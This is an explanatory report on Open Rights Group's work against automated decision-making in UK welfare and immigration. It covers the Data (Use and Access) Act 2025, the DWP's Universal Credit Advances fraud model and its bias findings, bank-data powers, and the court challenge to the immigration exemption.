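# Open Rights Group on automated decisions in UK welfare and immigration

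## Open Rights Group and the right to a human decision

Open Rights Group (ORG) is a British non-profit organisation, founded in 2005, that campaigns for privacy and free speech online. Its executive director is Jim Killock. ORG briefs MPs and peers before debates on bills, organises joint open letters with other groups, runs petitions and publishes research. It also goes to court, most notably with the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, over an exemption that lets the Home Office refuse data rights for the sake of immigration control.

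Much of Open Rights Group's recent work concerns two government departments. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits, including Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and checks claims for fraud and error. The Home Office decides who may enter and stay in the country, including on asylum claims. Both use software to sort, score or summarise cases, and the people affected cannot apply elsewhere.

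Data protection law gives those people some means of finding out what happened and objecting to it. The main statute is the UK GDPR, which the UK kept from EU law after Brexit and which applies together with the Data Protection Act 2018. A person can make a subject access request, which requires an organisation to give them a copy of the data it holds about them. They can also demand that it correct wrong data, ask how it uses the data and, for some decisions, ask for a human to review the case. These rights depend on each other, because a claimant who doesn't know about a fraud flag won't ask to see it, and can't correct a record they haven't seen. ORG's Mariano delli Santi, in *Data Use and Access Bill*, a November 2024 briefing for the House of Lords, called transparency "the first line of defence against unlawful uses of personal data".

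### Which decisions Article 22 covered

Until February 2026, the right to a human decision rested on Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which gave people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Stopping someone's benefit or refusing them a visa clearly has such an effect, while choosing which advert they see generally does not.

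An organisation could still let software decide alone if the person gave explicit consent, if a contract with the person required it, or if a law authorised it, as Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* sets out. A claimant who needs the money can hardly refuse consent, so the exception that mattered for a government department was legal authority. *The Data Use and Access Bill*, delli Santi's later briefing for the Commons (2025), points out that any such law had to contain suitable measures to protect the person's rights. A person facing a solely automated decision could still get a human to intervene, and could also give their own point of view and contest the outcome.

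A great deal therefore depended on the meaning of the word "solely". Suppose that software gives a benefit claim a risk score, an estimate of how likely fraud or error is. One office lets the software reject every claim above a certain score and send the rejection letter. Another office sends the flagged claims to an official, who has a long queue and approves each flag without opening a file. In a third office, the official opens the file, compares the documents with the flag, telephones the claimant and is free to pay the claim despite the flag.

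If the software rejects the claim and sends the letter, the decision is solely automated, and Article 22 applied. If an official reads the file, the decision is only partly automated, and Article 22 did not apply, even though the score determined whose file the official opened and whose money arrived late. The case is harder when an official approves flags without reading them. In law that decision should count as solely automated, because the official contributed nothing to it, but the department classifies its own decisions, its records show an official's name beside this one, and the claimant sees only a letter. Software that writes summaries raises a similar problem, because an official who reads only the summary of an interview exercises judgement, but on material that the software selected.

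In *Humans in the Lead* (2026), the law firm Shoosmiths told London Councils that human review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated and is also a compliance task under data protection law. An organisation can take a whole process outside the rule on solely automated decisions by putting a person at the end of it, so it has an incentive to overstate that person's role.

### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

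In 2021 a government taskforce on innovation and regulatory reform proposed deleting Article 22 or, if ministers found that too radical, permitting automated decisions and dropping human review of them. Elizabeth Denham, the outgoing head of the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), called the idea a "step backwards", according to HSF Kramer's *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (2021). The Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which contained a plan for automated decisions and a power to obtain bank data about benefit claimants, fell in 2024. The Labour government then took up the plan for automated decisions in its own bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025.

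Section 80 of the Act replaces Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Organisations may now let software alone take significant decisions about people, provided they give the person information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO as saying that the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that the government calls the new rules a "more permissive framework".

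Under Article 22, the department needed specific legal authority before it could let software refuse a claim. The new articles let it rely on its ordinary public task, one of the legal grounds that the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers. The claimant then has to ask for a human to review the decision, which somebody who is ill, short of money or unsure of their English may never do.

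Stricter rules still apply to special category data, the legal term for sensitive information such as health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. A solely automated decision that uses such data needs explicit consent, a contract, or a requirement or authorisation in law. Disability benefit decisions use health data, and asylum claims often depend on religion, politics or sexuality, so the rules should cover much of the two departments' work. They may protect people less than they seem to, because a department can often cite a statute as authority.

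The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same wording appears in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel rules for law enforcement in the Data Protection Act 2018, and the ICO applies the same test to Article 22A. Under the law enforcement rules, anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from their data. This should help claimants, because the more a risk score drives the outcome, the harder it is to call the official's part meaningful. However, the law sets no minimum for that involvement, such as a duty to open the file or spend a set amount of time on it.

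Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can also make regulations about when human involvement counts as meaningful, according to Computer Weekly. Delli Santi described Article 22D as a power to exempt chosen systems from the safeguards, which it would be if a minister declared a quick sign-off to be enough.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought section 80 into force on 5 February 2026 and left the old safeguards in place for earlier decisions. A duty on organisations to handle complaints about their use of data took effect on 19 June 2026. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* lists every data protection provision of the Act as in force.

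The guidance has taken longer. The ICO issued a draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. On 13 November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described this work as forthcoming. The delay matters because the ICO already knew of a problem with the central term, "meaningful human involvement". Its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), from May, refers to evidence that organisations apply the term inconsistently.

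### The argument over clause 80

While the Act was still a bill, ORG asked Parliament to drop clause 80, which became section 80, and to extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions. The second demand came from the ICO, which had recommended an extension in its reply to the government's 2021 consultation. ORG also organised support outside Parliament, and on 6 December 2024 it wrote to Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, together with trade unionists, academics, company heads and campaigners (Open Rights Group, 2024). Their letter acknowledged that automated decisions have benefits. Tom Quinn reported in *Civil Society Groups Urge UK Gov to Rethink AI Decision-Making Rules* that the signatories included Amnesty International UK and Privacy International.

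As proof that the article worked, delli Santi cited two European cases. In one, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for Uber and Ola drivers in a dispute over pay deductions and dismissals. The other, at the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. Both cases applied the EU's version of the article to private companies, so they are weak evidence that the article had ever restrained a British government department. The SCHUFA ruling does support the case for an extension, because the court treated a credit score as the automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. A fraud flag that an official nearly always follows is similar.

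ORG's main public sector example was the DWP's use of algorithms to flag claims for possible fraud. Article 22 probably did not apply where an official then checked the flag, so keeping the article would have changed little for those claimants, though extending it could have changed a lot. An extension would have needed a threshold, because officials use software in almost every decision and a right that covered all of them would be hard to administer.

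According to ORG's briefings, ministers said at a roundtable ORG attended that they wanted looser rules to encourage wider adoption of AI. Delli Santi replied that looser rules would encourage unsafe systems and lose the public's trust, which would eventually slow adoption. Both sides were making predictions. A survey by the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute gives ORG's prediction some support, since 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, although being more comfortable with AI does not necessarily lead people to adopt it.

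Ministers also said that the new articles made it clearer when safeguards apply. ORG denied that they added any clarity. ORG overstated its case, because the new law includes a test of meaningful involvement, which Article 22 lacked, though the test leaves much unresolved.

The last argument concerned Article 21 of the UK GDPR, the general right to object to the use of one's data. Ministers said that people could use it to opt out of automated decisions, but delli Santi answered that an organisation can override an objection by citing its own interests, whereas the right in Article 22 was "unconditional". That slightly overstates the Article 22 right, which has exceptions that the same briefing describes. The objector also doesn't carry the whole burden of proof under Article 21, because the organisation has to show compelling grounds for continuing. Still, Article 21 is a poor replacement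 for a rule that stopped the decision in advance, because people have to give reasons from their own situation and then wait for the organisation to weigh them.

ORG got part of what it wanted. The Labour bill left out several proposals from the abandoned one that ORG had opposed:

- a narrower definition of personal data
- a lower threshold for refusing data requests, which would have let organisations turn down "vexatious" ones
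- a duty on people to contact an organisation before they complained to the regulator
- a power for ministers to set the regulator's strategic priorities
- the abolition of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner

Many others had also objected to these plans, so it is hard to say how much credit ORG deserves. ORG lost outright on automated decisions, as Clause 80 became law and the extension did not. It also failed to stop a provision that limits responses to subject access requests to what a "reasonable and proportionate search" finds. delli Santi had warned that this would reward organisations whose systems make personal data hard to find. The provision took effect on the day of royal assent, according to Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told Computer Weekly that the Act had "decimated" protection against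 automated decisions.

### The demand for binding rules

A right to challenge a decision is of little use to people who do not know that software was involved. The government's answer is the algorithmic transparency register, a public list on which departments should describe their algorithmic tools under a common standard from 2022. It began with six records. By December 2024 it had 23, while the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had found 74 areas in which public bodies used automated decision-making, as the Conservative peer Lord Holmes pointed out after a debate on the bill. The shortfall is large, though some of those uses may fall outside the standard.

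With the Act in force, ORG turned to rules that would bind the state directly. On 3 September 2026 it launched a policy paper by the human rights lawyer Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, with forewords by Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs. According to the paper, the public sector has more than 1,500 AI contracts, with a reported value of £3.35 billion. ORG's briefings on the bill had defended a right that each person exercises alone, but Mackenzie-Gray Scott thinks such rights cannot be the main safeguard, because they leave it to members of the public to notice an unlawful system, understand it and then challenge it.

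He therefore places the duties on the state and its suppliers. Departments would assess each system against equality, data protection and human rights law before using it. High-risk systems would lose their approval after a fixed period unless a regulator renewed it, and departments would have to apply again to use a system for a new purpose. He also calls for regular audits, compulsory incident reports (perhaps through the transparency register), contracts that do not tie departments to one supplier, and open-source alternatives. An independent authority, answerable to Parliament, would enforce the rules.

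Mackenzie-Gray Scott sorts public tasks by how much they vary and whether an error could interfere with somebody's human rights. He considers AI suitable for routine tasks in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. He rules it out for varied tasks in which mistakes can violate rights, which would surely include asylum decisions. He finds routine tasks with serious consequences, such as many benefit checks, the hardest to judge. Software may do them reliably, but that creates a risk because officials who see it get case after case right stop checking and approve the rare bad decision too. If he is right, better software will not by itself make human review more meaningful, and may make it less so.

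The paper bases its argument on existing research and includes no new tests of DWP or Home Office systems. Its doubts about efficiency are the weaker part, because they rest partly on a government evaluation of Microsoft Copilot that found no evidence of higher productivity. Copilot is an office assistant, so those findings are a poor guide to software that scores claims.

Eleven days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which consists of MPs and peers, reached similar conclusions. After receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions, it called for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate the rest according to risk. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it also asks the government to strengthen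 the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and says that having a "human in the loop" does not in itself amount to meaningful involvement. This would address cases where an official approves flags without reading them. Claimants whose files an official reads because a score selected them would still need the wider extension that ORG had sought.

The government had two months to reply, until 14 November 2026. No response had appeared when ORG published its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) on 1 December. Killock signed the letter with representatives of nine other organisations, including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International, JUSTICE and the Public Law Project. They asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a bill that places duties on everyone who develops or uses AI, prohibits uses incompatible with human rights, sets up an independent regulator and contains no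 exemptions that would weaken people's protection. They also want the UK to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.

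## Fraud detection in Universal Credit

ORG's main public sector example in the debate on the bill is the DWP's search for fraud in Universal Credit, which uses two methods. Data matching compares records held by different bodies to find discrepancies. If a claimant declares no earnings but the tax records show a wage, an official can find out which is wrong. Risk scoring uses a model to find the characteristics that went with fraud in past claims, then scores each new claim on how closely it matches them. A claimant can use a payslip to dispute a discrepancy, but it is much harder to dispute a risk score because it is based on other people's fraud.

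The DWP disclosed little about risk scoring until others pressed it. In *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, the charity Public Law Project said it believed that the mention of a model in the department's accounts was the first confirmation that the DWP used machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud. Most of what has since become public concerns that model, known as the Advances model.

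### One request through the Advances model

New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the amount they expect to receive. In 2024–25 the DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. After applications moved online, fraudsters exploited the scheme. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, put the loss at £98 million to £147 million over 18 months (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The model, in use since 2021, was part of the DWP's response.

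When someone applies for a Universal Credit advance, the system sends data from their claim to a model that the DWP trained on past requests and their outcomes. The model estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. Counsel's *Good decision making* explains that requests scoring above a threshold go to DWP staff. If a request scores below the threshold and no other fraud check stops it, the applicant usually gets the money the same day. If it scores above, an employee reviews the available information and approves or declines it. Applicants approved after this review typically wait one day longer. Those refused can apply again, and their Universal Credit claim continues separately.

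The employee sees neither the score nor the fact that a model sent the case. The DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so staff cannot assume every case is suspicious. The DWP's entry on the algorithmic transparency register, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes this as a safeguard against human bias. It is a good safeguard, because people cannot defer to a score they never see. It also means the employee cannot tell the woman that software picked her out, and she has to appeal through the ordinary route without knowing.

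The DWP states in the same entry that the model makes no automated decisions. That appears to be right for refusals, but the entry also mentions requests that are "approved automatically", so software does seem to approve some requests on its own.

The DWP left 17 fields of the entry blank, citing the exemption in freedom of information law for material that could hamper the prevention of crime. The blank fields cover the model's design, how many requests it scores, the data behind it and how the DWP cleaned and checked that data. The entry also omits the threshold and the list of claim characteristics that the model uses. Fraudsters could exploit the threshold and the list, but it is harder to see how they would benefit from knowing whether the training data was complete. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project pointed out to Trendall that people can appeal against a refused freedom of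 information request but not against information being withheld from the register.

### An invented example of false flags

In this invented example, 3,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent and 97,000 are honest. A model flags 1,800 of the fraudulent claims, misses 1,200 and wrongly flags 3,880 honest claimants. Although these are only 4% of all honest claimants, they make up 68% of the 5,680 people flagged, because honest claimants far outnumber fraudulent ones.

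The 4% can also hide a difference between groups:

| Honest claimants (invented figures) | Number | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 77,600 | 2,328 | 3% |
| Smaller group | 19,400 | 1,552 | 8% |
| Total | 97,000 | 3,880 | 4% |

The smaller group makes up a fifth of honest claimants but receives two fifths of the false flags. Nobody can see this without knowing which group each claimant belongs to, so a department has to collect that information before it can test its model.

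The DWP usually defends the Advances model by saying that it is about three times as good at finding fraud as a random sample. The exact figure, 2.9, comes from the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published that July. The invented model is more than ten times as good as random selection, but most of its flags are wrong. If 3% of requests were fraudulent, a model 2.9 times as good as chance would be right in about 9% of its flags. The real share may be higher or lower, because the DWP gives the ratio without the underlying rates.

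### Whom the model flags

The Public Law Project used a freedom of information request to obtain an 11-page fairness analysis that the DWP carried out in February 2024. The DWP found statistically significant disparities in whom the model referred and in the outcomes for every characteristic it tested: age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not test race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* notes that redactions hid which age groups and nationalities fared worse, and whether disabled people were more or less likely to face a wrongful check. The DWP replied that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination because a human always made the decision. In December 2024 it refused to publish its equality impact assessment, arguing that publication would make the model less effective, as Parallel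 Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024) records.

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, concluded that the DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department promised to publish an analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The July 2025 assessment gave the public its first proper look at the size of the disparities. In the table, a value of 1 means that a group fared the same as its comparison group. A flag counts as upheld if an employee then refused the advance.

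| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that staff upheld the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The results for older claimants are the clearest sign of a fault. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff upheld flags on the older group only slightly more than half as often. The model flagged people aged 66 and over 49 times as often, but they made up only 0.1% of the data and few people that age can claim Universal Credit.

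The results for nationality are harder to interpret. Staff upheld flags on non-UK nationals about as often as flags on UK nationals, so flags were about equally reliable for both groups. But non-UK nationals received 2.27 times as many flags, and because a similar share was wrong, they also received about 2.27 times as many wrong ones. Honest non-UK applicants were therefore much more likely to face a check. Whether this is fair depends on whether fairness means equally reliable flags or an equal burden on honest people.

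The DWP considers a disparity acceptable if both ratios move in the same direction. It therefore accepted the results for couples, although staff upheld flags on couples only a quarter as often as flags on single people. It acknowledged that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, but described its concerns about discrimination as minimal.

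Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the assessment, because too few flagged claimants had answered the DWP's optional equality questions for it to test the others. The DWP did not count nationality as a protected characteristic, although section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 defines race as including nationality. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The DWP could try to fix this, for instance by asking a sample of flagged claimants to answer the equality questions.

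Big Brother Watch obtained further internal documents for a 2025 report. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, it reported that the model had profiled about a million people in a year with consistent, statistically significant bias, and that the DWP had gone to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. It also found disparities in several pilot tools. Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* shows the DWP stating in 2025 that the Advances model was its only machine learning model in live use at scale. Both accounts can be true if the other tools were still pilots.

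The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, visited the DWP and saw classified material. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it accepted that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor, and concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. The first finding does not explain the ratio of 2.27, because a model can flag one nationality more often through other characteristics that its members tend to share. The ratio also covers all non-UK nationals together, so it does not show how EU citizens in particular fared.

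### Human review and the savings

The best evidence in the DWP's favour comes from Foxglove, a legal campaign group that had hoped to sue it. In 2021 Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating an algorithm that appeared to single out disabled claimants. After three years, Foxglove reported in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that a caseworker reviewed every case without seeing the risk score, and that caseworkers received a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. Foxglove could not prove that the algorithm decided anything about a claim, and the case ended.

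Foxglove does not name the algorithm, but the safeguards closely resemble those of the Advances model. The 2025 figures fit Foxglove's conclusion about disability, since the model flagged people who reported an illness about a third as often as others. Reported illness is only a rough guide to disability, however. Foxglove also concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of a review. That may well be true of the caseworker's judgement, but the Advances model still selects most of the people who are reviewed.

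The DWP used to suspend claims that its software flagged while officials reviewed them, so a review could hurt claimants before anyone had made a decision. Neil Couling, a senior official, told MPs that the department had stopped routinely suspending these claims after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

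In December 2025 the DWP's permanent secretary, Peter Schofield, wrote to the Public Accounts Committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. His letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), attributes the savings to about 7,000 risky requests that staff then rejected. Trendall calculated that the model saved at most about £1.6 million a year. The DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. Selman said the figures raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. A DWP spokesperson answered that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call".

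Five months before the letter, the DWP had said the model helped cut advances fraud by more than half. Schofield's figures suggest that other controls caused most of that fall. He also told MPs that the DWP has no random checks that would measure fraud in advances exactly, and its estimate for 2024–25 runs from zero to £60 million. The model may deter some fraudsters, and direct savings would not include that effect, but nobody has measured it. Trendall reported that the DWP would describe the retraining in an effectiveness assessment. In July, the DWP sent the committee its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) about that assessment.

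### ORG's warning and the bank-data power

In November 2023 the Conservative government added a power to its data protection bill that would let the DWP demand information about claimants from their banks. The following month, ORG's Alexander Dolphin (2023) argued in *Government powers overdrawn* that the bill's measures would compound one another. The DWP would have more data to feed into its software, fewer limits on what the software could decide, and more grounds for refusing claimants a copy of their data. Claimants would then be more likely to be harmed by errors in their records and less likely to discover them. Open Rights Group's *DPDI Bill*, a press release on the same power, gives the example of refugees who send money to relatives abroad, which is legal but might look suspicious.

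Dolphin cited two foreign scandals as warnings. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of child benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. In Australia, by Dolphin's count, an automated debt recovery scheme wrongly accused 400,000 claimants of misreporting their income.

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, is a poor comparison for the Advances model. It spread a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights, compared the result with what they had reported, and often raised a debt that the person then had to disprove. An employee who checked the payslips first would have caught many of those errors. The Dutch case is closer and more troubling, because officials there manually checked the applications that a risk model selected, without knowing why it had selected them. Their review did not prevent the scandal, and much of the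 damage came when the authority then demanded that families repay whole years of benefit over minor mistakes. If the DWP wrongly refuses someone an advance, they go without a loan for a time, which can be serious for a person with no money, but the harm is not on that scale.

The DWP has also wronged people on a large scale without a predictive model. According to Credit Connect's *DWP faces scrutiny over bank account check powers*, it has agreed to correct the records of 26,000 carers it wrongly listed as overpaid, and it had pursued some of them for debt. Flawed guidance caused the errors.

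Others besides ORG opposed the bank-data power. Computer Weekly's *Information Commissioner questions DWP plan to monitor bank accounts of benefit claimants* reports that the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, questioned whether ministers had shown the power to be proportionate. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Financial monitoring, biometrics and surveillance* (2024) warned of mass AI-led checks on claimants' accounts. After the bill fell, Labour revived a version of the power in what became the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025.

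Under the Act, the DWP can send a bank an Eligibility Verification Notice. The bank then looks for accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the rules, for example because the holder has too much in savings, and sends their details to the DWP. JUSTICE's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill 2025* stresses that the DWP needs no suspicion of wrongdoing to do this. IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) explains that the method is data matching and does not give the DWP full bank statements. ORG's 2023 warning that the department could gain access to accounts "arbitrarily" therefore overstates what the final Act allows. Banks must still search the accounts of people whom nobody suspects, and Citizens Advice told MPs that this would probably lead to investigations of more innocent people. The DWP told the Public Accounts Committee that it had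 put safeguards in place. The committee asked it to report every year on how often it uses the powers and with what effect.

ORG's known contribution is its case against the 2023 version. By 2025 Big Brother Watch was leading the opposition, with an open letter to the work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, signed by groups including Age UK and Disability Rights UK, according to The Independent. Much of the combination that Dolphin feared is now law. Ministers obtained the bank data and loosened the rules on automated decisions, but they dropped the proposed lower threshold for refusing access requests.

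### The test in Targeted Case Reviews

The DWP is now trying out a model on a much larger part of the system, Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing Universal Credit awards are correct. According to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, they may find overpayment, underpayment or fraud. An error in a review can affect a claimant's whole benefit, whereas the Advances model only affects a loan.

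In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that the DWP replied on 22 October that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to help choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, and that staff would make all the decisions.

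The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. A review is not a fraud investigation, though it can lead to one, and the Advances model sends requests to staff for a check before payment. But the October answer relies heavily on the word "directly", and it also lists Targeted Case Reviews among the DWP's measures against fraud. An MP who read it would not have learned that a model might soon help choose people for these reviews. The DWP also did not mention the Advances model, for which it had already published ratios by age and nationality.

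The safeguards of the Advances model may not carry over to a model that selects existing awards for review. Hiding the score from staff would still help, but a review is far more demanding for the claimant than a one-day delay to a loan. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026), a claimant says the DWP repeatedly reviewed her Universal Credit claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. This is one person's account, and there is no sign that a model selected her claim. If the DWP adopts such a model, how many honest claimants it selects and how often it selects the same people will matter as much as who makes the final decision.

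## The court challenge to the immigration exemption

People can make subject access requests to the Home Office as well as the DWP, but since May 2018 the immigration exemption has let immigration officials withhold data if releasing it would be likely to harm immigration control. ORG and the3million sued over the exemption in August 2018. They lost in the High Court in 2019, won in the Court of Appeal in 2021, and won in both courts in 2023. Ministers rewrote the exemption after each defeat in the Court of Appeal, and a narrower version is still in force.

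The case concerned access to data, and no court ruled on whether the Home Office may use software to make or assist its decisions. Access still matters for contesting any decision, automated or not, and lawyers call it the "gateway" to the other data rights. For example, an asylum applicant who has not seen an AI summary of her interview cannot dispute it.

### How the exemption worked

Under earlier law, the Home Office relied on a general exemption for crime when it wanted to withhold immigration data. Parliament added a separate exemption in paragraph 4 of Schedule 2 to the Data Protection Act 2018. The High Court set out its terms in *R (Open Rights Group and anr) v SSHD and anr* (2019), where SSHD stands for the Home Secretary. It switched off people's rights to:

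- know what an organisation does with data that it collects from them or obtains from others
- see the data
- have it erased
- restrict its use
- object to its use

Any organisation that handled data for immigration control could use the exemption, including private landlords and airlines that operate removal flights. A council that passed information to the Home Office could keep this from the person concerned to the same extent as the Home Office could.

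The exemption applied only "to the extent that" respecting a right would be likely to prejudice immigration control, so an official was meant to black out the harmful lines of a file and release the rest. Judges had read "likely to prejudice" in older law as requiring a "very significant and weighty chance" of harm, though the harm did not have to be more likely than not.

The exemption did not cover the right to have wrong data corrected, but that right was hard to use without access to the data. For example, the Home Office might confuse an applicant with someone of the same name who overstayed a visa. When she asks for her file, an official who believes the note about overstaying might remove it from her copy, fearing that she will disappear if she learns of it. She can ask for mistakes to be corrected, but she doesn't know that there is one. She might not know that anything is missing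 either, because the Home Office's standard reply letter did not mention the use of an exemption. A Home Office witness told the High Court that the department would change the letter.

The claimants had evidence that Home Office records contained errors. In *The Open Rights Group v SSHD* (2021), the Court of Appeal cited a 2016 review for the immigration inspectorate, which found that 10% of Home Office database searches identifying someone as a person banks should refuse an account were wrong. The court also noted that 47% of appeals against immigration decisions succeeded in the second quarter of 2017. The 10% figure covers only one kind of check, and the 47% figure includes appeals that succeeded for reasons other than bad data.

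These errors particularly worried the3million, a group that EU citizens founded after the 2016 referendum to protect their right to keep living in the UK. Brexit meant that EU citizens in the UK would have to apply for a new immigration status, and the department handling their applications could refuse to show them its records. Before the first hearing, Open Rights Group's *High Court to hear judicial review of the immigration exemption* put the number affected at three million.

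The exemption also limited what people could learn about automated decisions. It left Article 22, the right to a human decision, intact. But the right of access includes the right to know that software alone made a decision and the logic it used, and the Home Office could withhold that information if disclosure would be likely to harm immigration control. A person could then have had a right to human review without knowing she had reason to ask for it. The Home Office's witness said the department took no adverse decisions solely by automated means.

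### Why the Home Office wanted it and how often it used it

That witness was Alison Samedi, the senior official responsible for data protection policy in the immigration system. Her main example was tipping off. If the Home Office has to tell a suspected overstayer that a member of the public has reported them, that person may abscond before officials can act. The Home Office also profiles travel records and marriages for signs of abuse, and people could obstruct this if they were free to object to the use of their data. They could also ask the Home Office to erase their immigration history.

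The government later added that applicants who saw a caseworker's notes might tailor their evidence to them, as the High Court recorded in *The3Million v Home Secretary* (2023). It also said the crime exemption was not enough because the Home Office prefers to deal with immigration offences through civil penalties and voluntary departures. This brings most of its data under the UK GDPR, which gives people stronger rights than the rules for law enforcement do.

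These are good reasons for having some exemption. By 2023 the claimants no longer disputed the need for one and challenged only its form.

The government's case is harder to reconcile with how often the Home Office used the exemption. In the first year of the 2018 Act, the Home Office received 27,984 access requests about the border and immigration system. Caseworkers took 18,332 of them forward for a response and relied on the exemption in 10,823, or 59%. This is the source of the 60% in Open Rights Group's *"Immigration exemption" ruled unlawful under GDPR*, which describes it as a share of requests. The share of all requests received that year is 39%, though caseworkers may have applied the exemption to some of the others later. The High Court gave a figure of 66% for the first five months of the 2022 version. ORG has also used a figure of 72%, which matches none of those that the courts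 cited. Comparing it with them would require knowing what period it covers and what it counts.

None of these percentages measures how much data the Home Office withheld. Samedi said that officials usually removed only small parts of a file, mostly entries about the Warnings Index, a database of people and documents of interest to the authorities. She also cited a check of 100 decisions, which found no blanket redaction. This answers the suggestion that the Home Office was refusing whole files, but a single line can decide an application. In 2023 the government still maintained that it was likely to need to withhold data only rarely, which is hard to reconcile with its use of the exemption in two thirds of requests.

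### Article 23 and the defeat of 2019

The legal argument turned on Article 23 of the GDPR, which lets a state restrict data rights for purposes such as public security or another important public interest. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must make it through a "legislative measure". Article 23(2) then requires this measure to contain specific provisions, where relevant, on eight matters:

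- the purposes or categories of processing
- the categories of personal data
- the scope of the restrictions
- safeguards against abuse and against unlawful access or transfer
- the organisations, or kinds of organisation, that may use the restriction
- storage periods and the safeguards that apply to them
- the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- people's right to know about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose

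ORG and the3million argued that the exemption was too vague and lacked these safeguards. Mr Justice Supperstone dismissed the claim on 3 October 2019. In his view, the exemption did not itself interfere with anybody's rights. It gave organisations an optional power, and each use had to be necessary and proportionate under the general law. He reasoned that a court should therefore strike it down only if it could not operate lawfully in most cases, and the claimants had brought no evidence of misuse. He found enough safeguards in the prejudice test, the rest of data protection law, and the right to complain to the regulator or go to court.

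The Information Commissioner, who intervened in the case, accepted that the exemption was clear enough to count as law but argued that it would be disproportionate without statutory guidance on its use. Supperstone rejected that argument too.

His reasoning has some appeal, since an official who withheld data needlessly would have been breaking the law anyway. But in practice it left enforcement to individual applicants, who would have had to find out that officials had withheld data before they could show that withholding it was disproportionate.

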